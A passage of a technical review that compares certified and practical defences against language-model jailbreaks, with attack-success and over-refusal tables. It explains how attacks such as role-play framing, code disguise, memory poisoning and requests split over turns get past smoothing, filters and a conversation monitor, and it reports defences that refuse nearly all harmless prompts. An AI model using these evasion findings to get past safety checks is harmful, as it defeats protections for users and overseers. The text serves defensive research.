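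Such certificates measure different kinds of changes, so a radius of three in one is not equivalent to a radius of three in another. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also pads prompts, and it explains that its token radius counts replacements within the padded region and does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix. Its radius for a version of SmoothLLM counts characters. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) covers simultaneous changes to text and images for safety filters that judge both.

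### Disrupting a prompt and then repairing it

Random character changes turn ordinary prompts into garbled text, which the model rarely saw in training. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The method randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of seven rewriting operations, including spelling correction, translation, summarising and paraphrasing. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a judge labels each answer as an acceptance or a refusal. If most answers are acceptances, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

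The repair rewrites the whole prompt and does not have to restore the characters that the first step changed, so the two steps need not cancel out. A small trained network can choose the operation for each prompt. With this network, GCG's success rate fell from 95.2% to 0% on Vicuna, and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model, it reached 22%. Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy fell only slightly, from 38.1% to 36.7%. Using 10 copies raised the running time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds.

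The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. If each copy independently leads to a refusal with probability α, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For 10 copies and a 95% guarantee, α must be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the binomial formula for SmoothLLM shows that 0.7 is enough. The stricter requirement does no harm. The bigger problem is that the theorem assumes a copy already resists more often than not, and does not identify which jailbreaks meet that condition.

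They try to fill this gap by assuming that α rises at a rate of at least L as the first step changes a larger share q of the prompt. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and the argument needs a minimum. That minimum is an assumption about how attacks behave, much like k-instability.

Their own results include attacks that don't satisfy the condition. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded on 38% of requests to Vicuna. If α had been above 0.887 for all of its prompts, it would have succeeded on fewer than 5%.

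### Voting over paraphrases without a proof

The rewriting operations come from SemanticSmooth, which Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. SemanticSmooth takes its vote over rewritten versions of the prompt instead of randomly damaged ones. A paraphrase can remove a nonsense suffix and still preserve an ordinary question, so the defence should affect harmless users less than SmoothLLM does. Ji and colleagues tested it on three models against three attacks and report that it balanced robustness and answer quality better than the other defences they compared.

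Like disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, SemanticSmooth can use a trained network to choose the operation. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, this reduced PAIR's success rate from 42% with random selection to 22%.

SemanticSmooth does not list a certificate among its contributions, and one would be hard to derive. With random masking, we can calculate how many copies contain an edited token, but a paraphrase depends on the whole prompt, so one edited word could change every paraphrase, and no simple formula limits the effect. The voting theorem from disrupt-and-rectify smoothing also applies to SemanticSmooth, but only for prompts whose paraphrases the model already refuses more often than not.

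## Which defences block more attacks in the same test

An operator choosing a defence wants to know how many current jailbreaks it stops, as well as what anyone has proved about it. Several research groups have tested certified and practical defences on the same model, with the same attacks and judge, so we can compare how many attacks each kind lets through.

A certified bound is a different quantity from the ASRs measured in these tests. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check is certified to miss at most 8% of Kumar and colleagues' harmful requests, but only for suffixes within the length limit. A measured ASR may be lower, because the attacker may not find the worst suffix and the model may refuse requests that the filter misses. It may also be far higher if the attacks rewrite the request. A certified defence's success against an attack outside its certificate is empirical evidence,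 just like a good result for a self-reminder.

### Nine attacks on one model

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*. They built an agent in which one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, decides whether to use tools and a second model writes the answer. They added 16 defences, one at a time. In the jailbreak test, the second model was Llama-3.1-8B, and they tried nine attacks on each of the first 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, with manual checks.

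The table gives results for ten of the 17 set-ups. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the agent refused fully or partly. These prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. The times are averages per XSTest request and include about nine seconds for the decision about tools.

| Defence | Jailbreak ASR, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen | Time, Llama | Time, Qwen |
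|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 14 s | 72 s |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 2.8% | 19 s | 86 s |
| Demonstrations of refusal | 20.2% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 13 s | 79 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 59 s | 825 s |
| RPO | 10.0% | 57.2% | 16.0% | 150 s | 194 s |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% | 15 s | 67 s |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.2% | 17.6% | 7.2% | 14 s | 71 s |
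| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 16 s | 141 s |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0.7% | 33.2% | 18.8% | 41 s | 131 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 14 s | 71 s |

Erase-and-check did worst of the 16 defences on jailbreaks, with 95 of 450 attempts succeeding. Almost as many succeeded against SmoothLLM and the demonstrations, but only 29 succeeded against the self-reminder. The self-reminder also did at least as well as erase-and-check on each of the nine attacks, so weighting the attacks differently could not reverse the order of these two defences.

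The certificates could make little difference against the chosen attacks, because GCG succeeded on none of the 50 requests even without a defence, and most successes came from fluent or disguised prompts. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts over many rounds, succeeded on 76% of requests without a defence, 46% with erase-and-check and 20% with the self-reminder. CodeChameleon, which hides the request inside a coding task, succeeded on 62%, 18% and 18% respectively.

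Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped all 450 attacks, but it also blocked all 250 harmless prompts on both models. Robust Aligned, a defence that checks how the model responds to randomly shortened copies of a prompt, also refused every harmless prompt but still let 6.7% of the jailbreaks through.

The self-reminder's low ASR also came with more over-refusal, which rose from 8% to 22% on Llama. Xie and colleagues were unlikely to notice this increase because they tested the defence on ordinary language tasks. SafeProbing avoided this trade-off better than any other defence in the table. It probes whether the model has detected danger while generating text, and it cut the ASR to 5.1% on Llama with no rise in over-refusal. But it took twice as long on Qwen, and defences of this type usually need access to a model's internals.

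Mia and colleagues' results for RPO are hard to reconcile with those of Zhou and colleagues, who reported a modest loss of quality and almost no extra computation. Processing a 20-token string cannot by itself take more than two minutes. Mia and colleagues may have run a different version, or the string may have made Llama write much longer responses, since the average token count rose from 298 to 3,007.

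Mia and colleagues also report ASRs on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, but these are plain requests with no jailbreak. Without a defence, Llama complied with 2.5% of them and Qwen with 3.7%. SmoothLLM raised the rates to 8.0% and 11.5%, perhaps because its random character changes can obscure the words that would have prompted a refusal. The paper's overall scores for security, utility and efficiency use these plain requests and leave out the jailbreaks. Llama with no defence therefore came second overall, even though a third of jailbreaks succeeded against it. The paper has no equivalent of the nine-attack test with Qwen as the answering model.

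The token counts are also a poor measure of how much computation a defence needs. With SmoothLLM, Llama took almost 12 times as long to produce its final answer, but the reported number of tokens rose by only a quarter. The count apparently omits most of the altered copies of the prompt that the model had to answer.

### Over-refusal and the choice of filter

With erase-and-check, the agent refused 46.8% of the harmless prompts when Llama wrote the answers and 2.8% when Qwen did. The procedure is the same, so the filter or its settings probably caused the gap. Mia and colleagues do not name the filter when they describe their set-up, but the gap would make sense if each model acted as its own filter.

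Lin and colleagues had the same problem when they compared disrupt-and-rectify smoothing with other defences. They created jailbreaks against undefended models and replayed them on defended ones. The table averages their results over Vicuna, Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5, except for GCG, which they did not run on GPT-3.5. The last column shows accuracy on harmless instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. The last two defences use a trained network to choose how to rewrite each prompt.

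| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 49.5% | 58.8% | 49.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% | 45.5% | 58.8% | 49.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 3.4% | 5.5% | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.1% | 29.0% | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| SemanticSmooth | 1.5% | 16.0% | 33.5% | 45.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0.3% | 11.0% | 27.0% | 47.4% |

Erase-and-check was the best defence against PAIR, but it reduced instruction accuracy by about two fifths. A filter doesn't change the prompts it accepts, so nearly all of that loss should come from harmless instructions that it blocked. On Vicuna, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 19.3%, which suggests that the filter blocked about half of the harmless instructions. Kumar and colleagues had measured false alarm rates of about 6% or less. Lin and colleagues describe the procedure as an exhaustive search over substrings,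 so their rate may be higher because they erased far more text per prompt. Their instructions may also have been longer than the 15-token prompts in the original test.

Against nonsense suffixes, the certified defences had no advantage in measured ASR. The perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack on all three models and lowered accuracy by half a point. Erase-and-check stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna and Llama-2 but let through 10.3% on Qwen2.5. If those suffixes were within the length limit, its own safety filter must have missed at least that share of the requests with the suffixes removed. Unlike the perplexity filter, erase-and-check can also be certified against suffixes that nobody has tested.

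SmoothLLM did worse than erase-and-check against all three attacks and also had slightly lower instruction accuracy. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing did well on every measure, but it is Lin and colleagues' own method and the only one for which they give running times. Reducing the copies of each prompt from ten to two cut its running time from 7.7 seconds to 1.6, and GCG's success rate stayed at 1% or below.

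### Stored jailbreaks from JailbreakBench

Erase-and-check also did well in a test in *SecurityLingua* by Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), who were likewise promoting their own method. Their method uses a small model to pick out the words that express the user's apparent aim. The operator adds these words to the system prompt and leaves the user's message unchanged.

Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench's toolkit to test four kinds of attack (GCG, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks and a random search over tokens) on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the average over all 12 combinations of attack and model, and two of the results for random search. The researchers measured refusals on exam questions put to GPT-4. The extra times assume that the operator runs the checks one after another.

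| Defence | Average ASR | Random search, Llama-2 | Random search, GPT-4 | Exam questions refused | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% | 78% | – | – | – |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 0% | 56% | 4.1% | 4,260 | 2.0 s |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 25% | 10% | 3.8% | about 9,000 | 4.2 s |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 5% | 3% | 0.0% | 32 | 0.025 s |

Three practical defences were less effective than erase-and-check. The average ASR was 21% with a perplexity filter, 10% with a prompt that made the model analyse the user's intention first, and 6% with a classifier that Li and colleagues had trained themselves. (In the paper's text, the figures for erase-and-check and intention analysis have changed places, but the individual results average to 4% and 10%.)

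Half of the 12 combinations had an ASR of 4% or less without a defence, and the handwritten jailbreaks never worked. The averages therefore depend heavily on random search. Which of the two certified defences blocked more random-search attacks varied by model. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM stopped every attack, while a quarter got past erase-and-check. On GPT-4, 56% got past SmoothLLM and 10% got past erase-and-check.

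The version of erase-and-check in this test probably had no certificate, because Li and colleagues had it check 20 randomly chosen variations of each prompt, much like the uncertified RandEC. It still used twice as many tokens as SmoothLLM. Running the checks in parallel reduced the extra time to 0.88 seconds for erase-and-check and 0.5 seconds for SmoothLLM.

The refusal rates in the table probably understate how often a public chatbot would refuse harmless questions, because exam questions seldom sound like harmful requests. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 69.7% to 58.0% with SmoothLLM but only to 69.3% with erase-and-check. These scores seem to exclude refused questions, because the perplexity filter scored 96.1% on a science exam while refusing 5.7% of the questions, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. If we count refusals as wrong answers, accuracy with erase-and-check is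 about 67%.

Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so SecurityLingua's first place deserves some caution. This concern applies less to the order of the other defences. But neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested a self-reminder, so their results don't show whether erase-and-check would have blocked more attacks than one. Mia and colleagues compared the two, and the self-reminder blocked more, but only on one answering model.

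### Self-reminders on Mistral and Llama

How well a self-reminder works depends heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues tested five practical defences, and no certified ones, against 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each attack they report the relative fall in ASR,

(α − α_d)/α,

where α is the ASR without the defence and α_d is the ASR with it. This measure can hide large differences in the remaining risk. On Llama, the self-reminder's 62% fall for a multi-turn attack leaves an ASR of about 26%, because the attack started at 68%. Its 100% fall for an attack that scrambles the text removed only 11 percentage points.

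The table averages the falls over the 13 attacks and gives the extra cost.

| Defence | Average fall, Mistral | Average fall, Llama | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Guard based on hidden states | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |

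On Llama, the self-reminder did about as well as the guard based on hidden states, but on Mistral it came last. Xu and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to that model's weaker safety training, which fits Xie and colleagues' poor results on Vicuna. Llama Guard is a separate model, so it does not rely on the safety training of the model it protects. However, it stopped none of the successful PAIR attacks on Llama, possibly because prompts that get past a better-trained model are also harder for a classifier to detect.

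Circuit breakers add overhead mainly during training. Of the other defences, the self-reminder added the least. Llama Guard needed about 15 gigabytes of extra memory and the hidden-state guard about 6. Aligner, which uses a second model to rewrite the first one's answers, was slow and sometimes spoiled correct answers. The other defences had little effect on accuracy in mathematics and logic, but Xu and colleagues did not report how often these defences refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

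Self-reminders did much better on Mistral in a smaller test. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) report that half of the attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded without a reminder and 10% with one, while Llama-3.1-8B's ASR fell from 45% to 5%. They used only 20 prompts per model, ten with disguised text and ten with role-play. The Mistral-7B result therefore rests on two successful attacks in 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32% for the true rate.

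The judge in this test is a bigger concern than the sample. It counted any answer as a successful attack unless it contained a stock refusal phrase or had fewer than 50 characters. Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that the judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In their main test of seven models, at least 80 of the 472 answers counted as successes were such refusals, 49 of them from Llama-3.1. A confused reply to an encoded request could also count as a success. If the reminder led the model to use a stock refusal phrase instead, the measured ASR would fall even if no harmful answer had been prevented.

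The wording of the reminder may also explain some of the difference. Niloy and Rahaman told the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their encoding or assumed role, which names both kinds of attack in the test. Even in Xu and colleagues' results for Mistral, the self-reminder cut successful attacks by 78% when the attack translated the request, 55% when it encoded the request and 70% when it varied existing jailbreak templates, but by only 1% for persuasive rewriting and 15% for PAIR. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures, although the reminder did nothing against one of Xu and colleagues' text disguises, which reverses parts of the request.

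Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests. They also tried paraphrasing each prompt before the model answered it. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. They rightly treat the increase as weak evidence, because it amounts to two extra successful attacks.

### How the attack mix changes the order

An average ASR depends on how much weight the tester gives to each attack. If attack a makes up a share w_a of the test, then

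average ASR = Σ w_a × ASR_a.

In Mia and colleagues' results, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check have almost the same overall attack success rate (ASR) but differ widely on individual attacks. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 6% of requests with SmoothLLM and 32% with erase-and-check. CodeChameleon succeeded on 60% with SmoothLLM and 18% with erase-and-check. In a test of just these two attacks, SmoothLLM would have the lower ASR only if DeepInception made up more than about 62% of the attempts. Nobody knows what mix of attacks a real service will face, since that depends on what its attackers will try.

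A different group of attacks can reverse the clearest ordering of defences in the study. Mia and colleagues also tested a few defences on harmful tasks for agents, again with Llama-3.1 writing the final answer. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, MINJA plants harmful material in the agent's memory, and TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps. The percentages match counts out of 52 tasks.

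| Defence | AgenticRed | MINJA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Self-reminder | 19.2% | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| Demonstrations of refusal | 19.2% | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 7.7% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Self-evaluation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Here erase-and-check did better than the self-reminder on two attacks and equally well on the third. AgenticRed succeeded four times against erase-and-check and ten times against the self-reminder, and TRACE succeeded once and six times. These numbers are small, so they are at best weak evidence of a reversal. Erase-and-check may also have done better partly because it blocks prompts readily, as it refused many harmless ones with the same model. Self-evaluation, in which a model checks whether the text is harmful, stopped every attack in this test but let through 17.8% of the jailbreaks in the nine-attack test. It also raised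 the average time under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

These ASRs cover only the agent's final answer. With self-evaluation, no final answer under TRACE was harmful, but the judge rated 93.6% of the agent's plans unsafe. An agent that can send messages or run code may do harm before it writes a final answer, so its operator would need to measure its actions too.

Differences in procedure also make it unsafe to compare ASRs across studies. Aligner reduced the average ASR by 88% in Mia and colleagues' nine-attack test on Llama-3.1, but by an average of only 39% across Xu and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3. The two groups used different attacks, requests and judges, and slightly different models. Xu and colleagues also describe a procedure in which attacks can revise their prompts using the defended system's replies, while Lin and colleagues' main test replays finished prompts, which are usually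 easier to stop.

Even within one study, small gaps between defences may be noise. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it should never make an attack more successful, yet in Mia and colleagues' test PAIR succeeded on 28% of requests with it and 22% without it. Li and colleagues' classifier also only blocks prompts, but handwritten jailbreaks that had never worked on the undefended models succeeded 2% to 4% of the time when the classifier was added. The testers may have generated new attacks for each defence, or the models may have answered the same prompts differently on a second run. With 50 or 100 requests per attack, a difference of a few percentage points between two defences is weak evidence that either is better.

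## Whether the certificates cover the attacks people use

Erase-and-check let through about a fifth of the jailbreaks in Mia and colleagues' test. None of those failures contradicts its theorem, which is correctly proved but covers only a limited number of tokens added to a harmful request. An operator who took "certified" to mean "safe against jailbreaks" would be badly misled.

### Unsound certificates and certificates that don't apply

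A certificate is unsound if any attack in the set it covers could beat the stated bound. The cause is a mistake in the proof or its application. For example, Cheng and colleagues reported a certified radius of 14.6 edited tokens, but their proof does not guarantee safety against even one edit at the setting they used.

A certificate applies only to attacks in the set it covers. Attacks outside that set can succeed even if the proof is correct.

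It is hard to tell in advance whether SmoothLLM's certificate applies to an attack, because a suffix doesn't show how many character changes will stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the original k-unstable condition, which the certificate assumes, "rarely holds in practice", so the theorem is true but covers few real attacks.

### What each certificate covers

Most of these certificates cover a limited set of changes that an attacker can make to a harmful request. The table compares those changes with three common ways of writing a jailbreak.

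| Certificate | Changes it covers | Role-play framing | Paraphrase | Request spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to d added tokens, request intact | Only if short and the request stays intact | No | No |
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that fail after k character changes | Only if equally fragile | Only if equally fragile | No |
| Voting over masked copies | A few replaced tokens | No | Only if it replaces very few tokens | No |
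| Multi-turn certificate | A few changed characters per message | No | No, beyond a short word | Only if every message stays close to a reference message |

Erase-and-check comes closest to covering role-play, because its proof holds for fluent text as well as nonsense. If an attacker puts a story in front of an unchanged request, deleting the story exposes the request. But long stories require many checks. The prompts in the audit described below average about 396 tokens, and an AdvBench request has about 15. Erasing every continuous block up to the length of such a story would take about 78,000 checks per prompt, each with some chance of a false alarm. A story on both sides of the request would require far more checks.

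The multi-turn certificate is newer. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from a simple bound. If the model has at least a probability p of staying safe in each turn, whatever happened earlier and whatever permitted message the attacker sends, then

Pr(safe for all k turns) ≥ p^k.

With p = 95%, this guarantees at least a 60% chance of staying safe over ten turns and 36% over 20. Liu and colleagues tighten the bound by grouping similar conversations into clusters, then bounding the chance of staying safe within a cluster and when moving between clusters. This raises the guarantee for GPT-4o over five turns from 44% to 55%. For Llama-2 over 20 turns, the guarantee is only 2%.

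These figures cover changes of up to five characters per message. In a Crescendo attack, the attacker writes new messages throughout, moving step by step from harmless questions to harmful ones, and Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover it. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of their five-turn Crescendo conversations, above the certified 55%, but this result does not extend the guarantee to Crescendo. Even the 55% depends on samples drawn from clusters built from safe conversations, so an attacker might steer the conversation somewhere the samples did not represent.

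### Edit budgets and a 20-token suffix

Many certificates can't cover a GCG suffix of the usual 20 tokens, let alone a full rewrite. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a GPT-4o safety detector against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. With a padded region for the suffix, it certifies a Llama-3-8B detector against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens in that region. Both results concern the detector's label, and certifying a model's answer may remain difficult, according to the paper.

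Masking works especially badly against 20-token suffixes. A defence that masks each token independently can keep a majority only if it masks the whole suffix at least half the time, so it must mask each token with a probability of at least 96.6% (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5). On average, that leaves half a token of a 15-token request. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* also finds that the masking bound weakens exponentially with suffix length, and gets stronger certificates by replacing tokens at random instead.

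Erase-and-check covers a 20-token suffix, but it may also flag harmless prompts, because 20 fluent tokens can change what a request means. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that a suffix could tell the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. This arguably makes the whole prompt harmless, but erase-and-check would still flag it if the filter recognised the original request.

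A full rewrite changes most of the request's tokens and may add hundreds more. None of the budgets above comes close to covering that.

### An audit with public jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against such prompts. Two were SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. Three had only empirical support against jailbreaks: a perplexity filter, SemanticSmooth, and self-denoised smoothing, which masks random tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote. The sixth was a monitor that checks a conversation after each turn. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption it depends on and predicted how the results would look if semantic attacks broke that assumption. They report that they fixed these predictions before inspecting the results.

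The study ran six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. The single-turn test used 100 prompts, most from more than 40 public sources such as forums, code repositories and papers. The attackers did not know which defence was in place. The study produced 13,800 records, but many repeat the same prompts under different settings.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The monitor was tested on separate four-turn attacks that split a request into innocent-looking parts, so its column is not comparable with the others.

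| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | SemanticSmooth | Perplexity filter | Monitor, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
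| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 42.1 |

No single-turn defence lowered the average ASR by more than three points. Two of these defences rewrite the prompt, but a faithful rewrite of a role-play jailbreak preserves the jailbreak. Self-denoised smoothing halved the ASR on Granite, but on Phi-4 its ASR was higher than with no defence.

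### Character changes that raised the attack success rate

When SmoothLLM swapped a tenth of the characters in each of ten copies of the prompt, the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. SmoothLLM assumes that small character changes break an attack, and that assumption failed here. A few misspelt words don't change the request in a fictional scenario, so most copies still contain it and the vote can't remove it.

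That explains why SmoothLLM didn't help, but not why it might do harm. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the wording that Phi-4's safety training taught it to refuse. Mia and colleagues' results give this some support, since SmoothLLM also made their models comply more often with plain harmful requests.

The 14-point increase is still weak evidence. Its p-value is about 0.03 before correcting for the 30 combinations of model and single-turn defence in the study. More importantly, the study contains changes of similar size that the defences can't have caused. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet DeepSeek's ASR rose from 0% to 11% with it. Whatever caused that rise could also account for much of the change on Phi-4.

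### Erasing more tokens made no difference

Erase-and-check assumes that deleting the attacker's text will leave a recognisable harmful request. Pratap and colleagues deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens on average). The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three limits.

This is to be expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt. Removing the end of a story leaves a shorter version of the same story, and a filter that accepted the full version will probably accept the shorter one too. Every version of the prompt was rated safe in 84.3% of the records and unsafe in the other 15.7%, so no record had a mixture.

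The audit may not have implemented erase-and-check correctly. Of the 283 "unsafe" records, 91 counted as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. But under Kumar and colleagues' rule, a single flag blocks the prompt. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defence should have stopped all 91, which would have reduced the overall ASR from 13.2% to about 8.1%. The audit would then overstate how badly erase-and-check did, although more than 140 jailbreaks would still have succeeded.

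### A filter with no detections

The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The filter works only if attacks look statistically unusual, and these prompts were ordinary English. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed the filter, had already warned that it fails on prompts people write by hand.

The 3,000 records also make the evidence look larger than it is. They come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, and changing the threshold does not create a new attack. If we count only the 100 prompts, the true detection rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would still be far too low to be useful.

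The ASRs in this test are harder to interpret. Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11% and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%, even though the perplexity detector never fired. Pratap and colleagues mention a separate token-ratio rule that filtered 803 records, which might explain the fall on Phi-4, but no filter can explain the rise on Gemma.

### A monitor that stayed silent

The monitor gives each turn a score ℓ_i, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation. It then keeps a running total,

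G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),

and raises an alarm when G_i reaches a threshold. This rule, called CUSUM, detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. But the proof assumes that the scores are positive on average once an attack begins. If every turn looks innocent, the total keeps returning to zero.

Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (87.9%). It raised alarms slightly more often in the other conversations (15.1%) than in the successful jailbreaks (12.1%). Pratap and colleagues treat the 15.1% as a false-alarm rate on clean conversations. However, the test seems to have consisted entirely of attacks, so many of these alarms may have correctly identified attacks that the model resisted or the monitor stopped. The 15.1% does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt an ordinary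 user.

The published monitor looks at the whole conversation so far, and its developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They did not specify a rule for adding up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied CUSUM and applied it to scores for individual turns. Scoring turns individually could discard the information that reveals a split request. Half of the records used a keyword scorer, which would miss a request expressed in other words, and the main result combines these with records scored by a language model. The 87.9% figure is good evidence against this particular monitor but much weaker evidence against monitoring conversations in general.

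### Choosing a model or choosing a defence

On single-turn prompts, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. With no defence, Gemma, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen refused all 100 prompts, while Granite complied with at least 28% under every defence. An operator using Granite would gain more by switching to one of those four models than by adding any of the five single-turn defences.

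Multi-turn attacks changed the ranking of the models. The jailbreak success rate against DeepSeek rose from zero to 75.7%, the worst result of the six, and the rate against Qwen reached 34.9%. Only OLMo did well in both tests. Refusing familiar single-message jailbreaks was therefore a poor predictor of how a model would handle a request spread over a conversation.

Pratap and colleagues did not run the multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the 42.1% average doesn't show whether the monitor helped. The monitor rarely raised an alarm, so the results without it would probably be similar. They also left out safety prompts, safety tuning and output classifiers, so the finding that models matter more than defences applies only to the defences they tested.

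### What the audit leaves open

The most important missing test is a run with GCG suffixes. If these versions of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check stopped GCG but not the public jailbreaks, this would show that the type of attack made the difference. Without this comparison, readers may be unable to tell a failed assumption from a faulty implementation.

The prompt set is also small, so Phi-4's 24 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 33% on similar prompts. Many of the prompts had circulated publicly, so developers may have trained their models on them, which could explain why four models refused every prompt.

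Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked some of its labels, but the description of that check gives no error rate. The four zeros do suggest that the judge rarely mislabels a plain refusal as a jailbreak. The models are all of moderate size, and larger commercial systems might respond differently to the attacks and the defences.

These problems affect the size of the reported failures more than the main conclusion about coverage. The definition of an edit budget determines whether a rewritten request falls outside it, regardless of the judge or the sample.

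### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers can answer that stating a condition helps operators, who can check it before they deploy a defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measure how often an attack survives a given number of changed characters, then use that rate in the certificate. In one example, they ask for ten changes and allow a 10% chance that the attack still works. An operator could run the same test on role-play prompts and find that the certificate is no use against them.

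Pratap and colleagues agree with this part of the case. They recommend publishing every defence's main assumption in a form that others can test. They also suggest checking whether a vote has enough copies to prove anything. At the confidence level they use, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to establish that a majority of all possible copies would agree. But testing an assumption on known attacks does not establish that it will hold for future ones.

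A second reply is that researchers can widen the set of changes the certificates cover. Liu and colleagues' framework could accept larger changes, including changes in meaning, if somebody supplied a certificate for each turn under those changes. Supplying those certificates is most of the problem, since nobody has a simple measure of distance that includes every harmful paraphrase and excludes harmless questions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids the problem by certifying text comparisons only over a finite, declared list of edits, such as particular synonyms, so an attacker can still use a paraphrase that isn't on the list. Adding edits to the list can only weaken the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

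Another approach fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the model's randomly sampled answer is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous lower and upper bounds on this probability. Safety-trained models produce harmful answers so rarely that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, so the method guides generation towards them. It could assess any prompt, including a role-play prompt, but each result would hold only for the prompt assessed.

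Certifiers can also rightly say that a guarantee's failure to cover an attack is no evidence that the defence will fail against it. SmoothLLM, for example, lowered the ASR in Mia and colleagues' test even though its certificate had little bearing on the attacks there. A certificate against suffixes could also be worth having if it forced attackers to give up an easy automated method, but an audit without suffix attacks can't measure that benefit.

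How much the guarantee is worth depends on the share of attacks it covers. If a share c of attempts falls inside the covered set and the certificate limits failure there to p, the overall guarantee is

ASR ≤ c × p + (1 − c).

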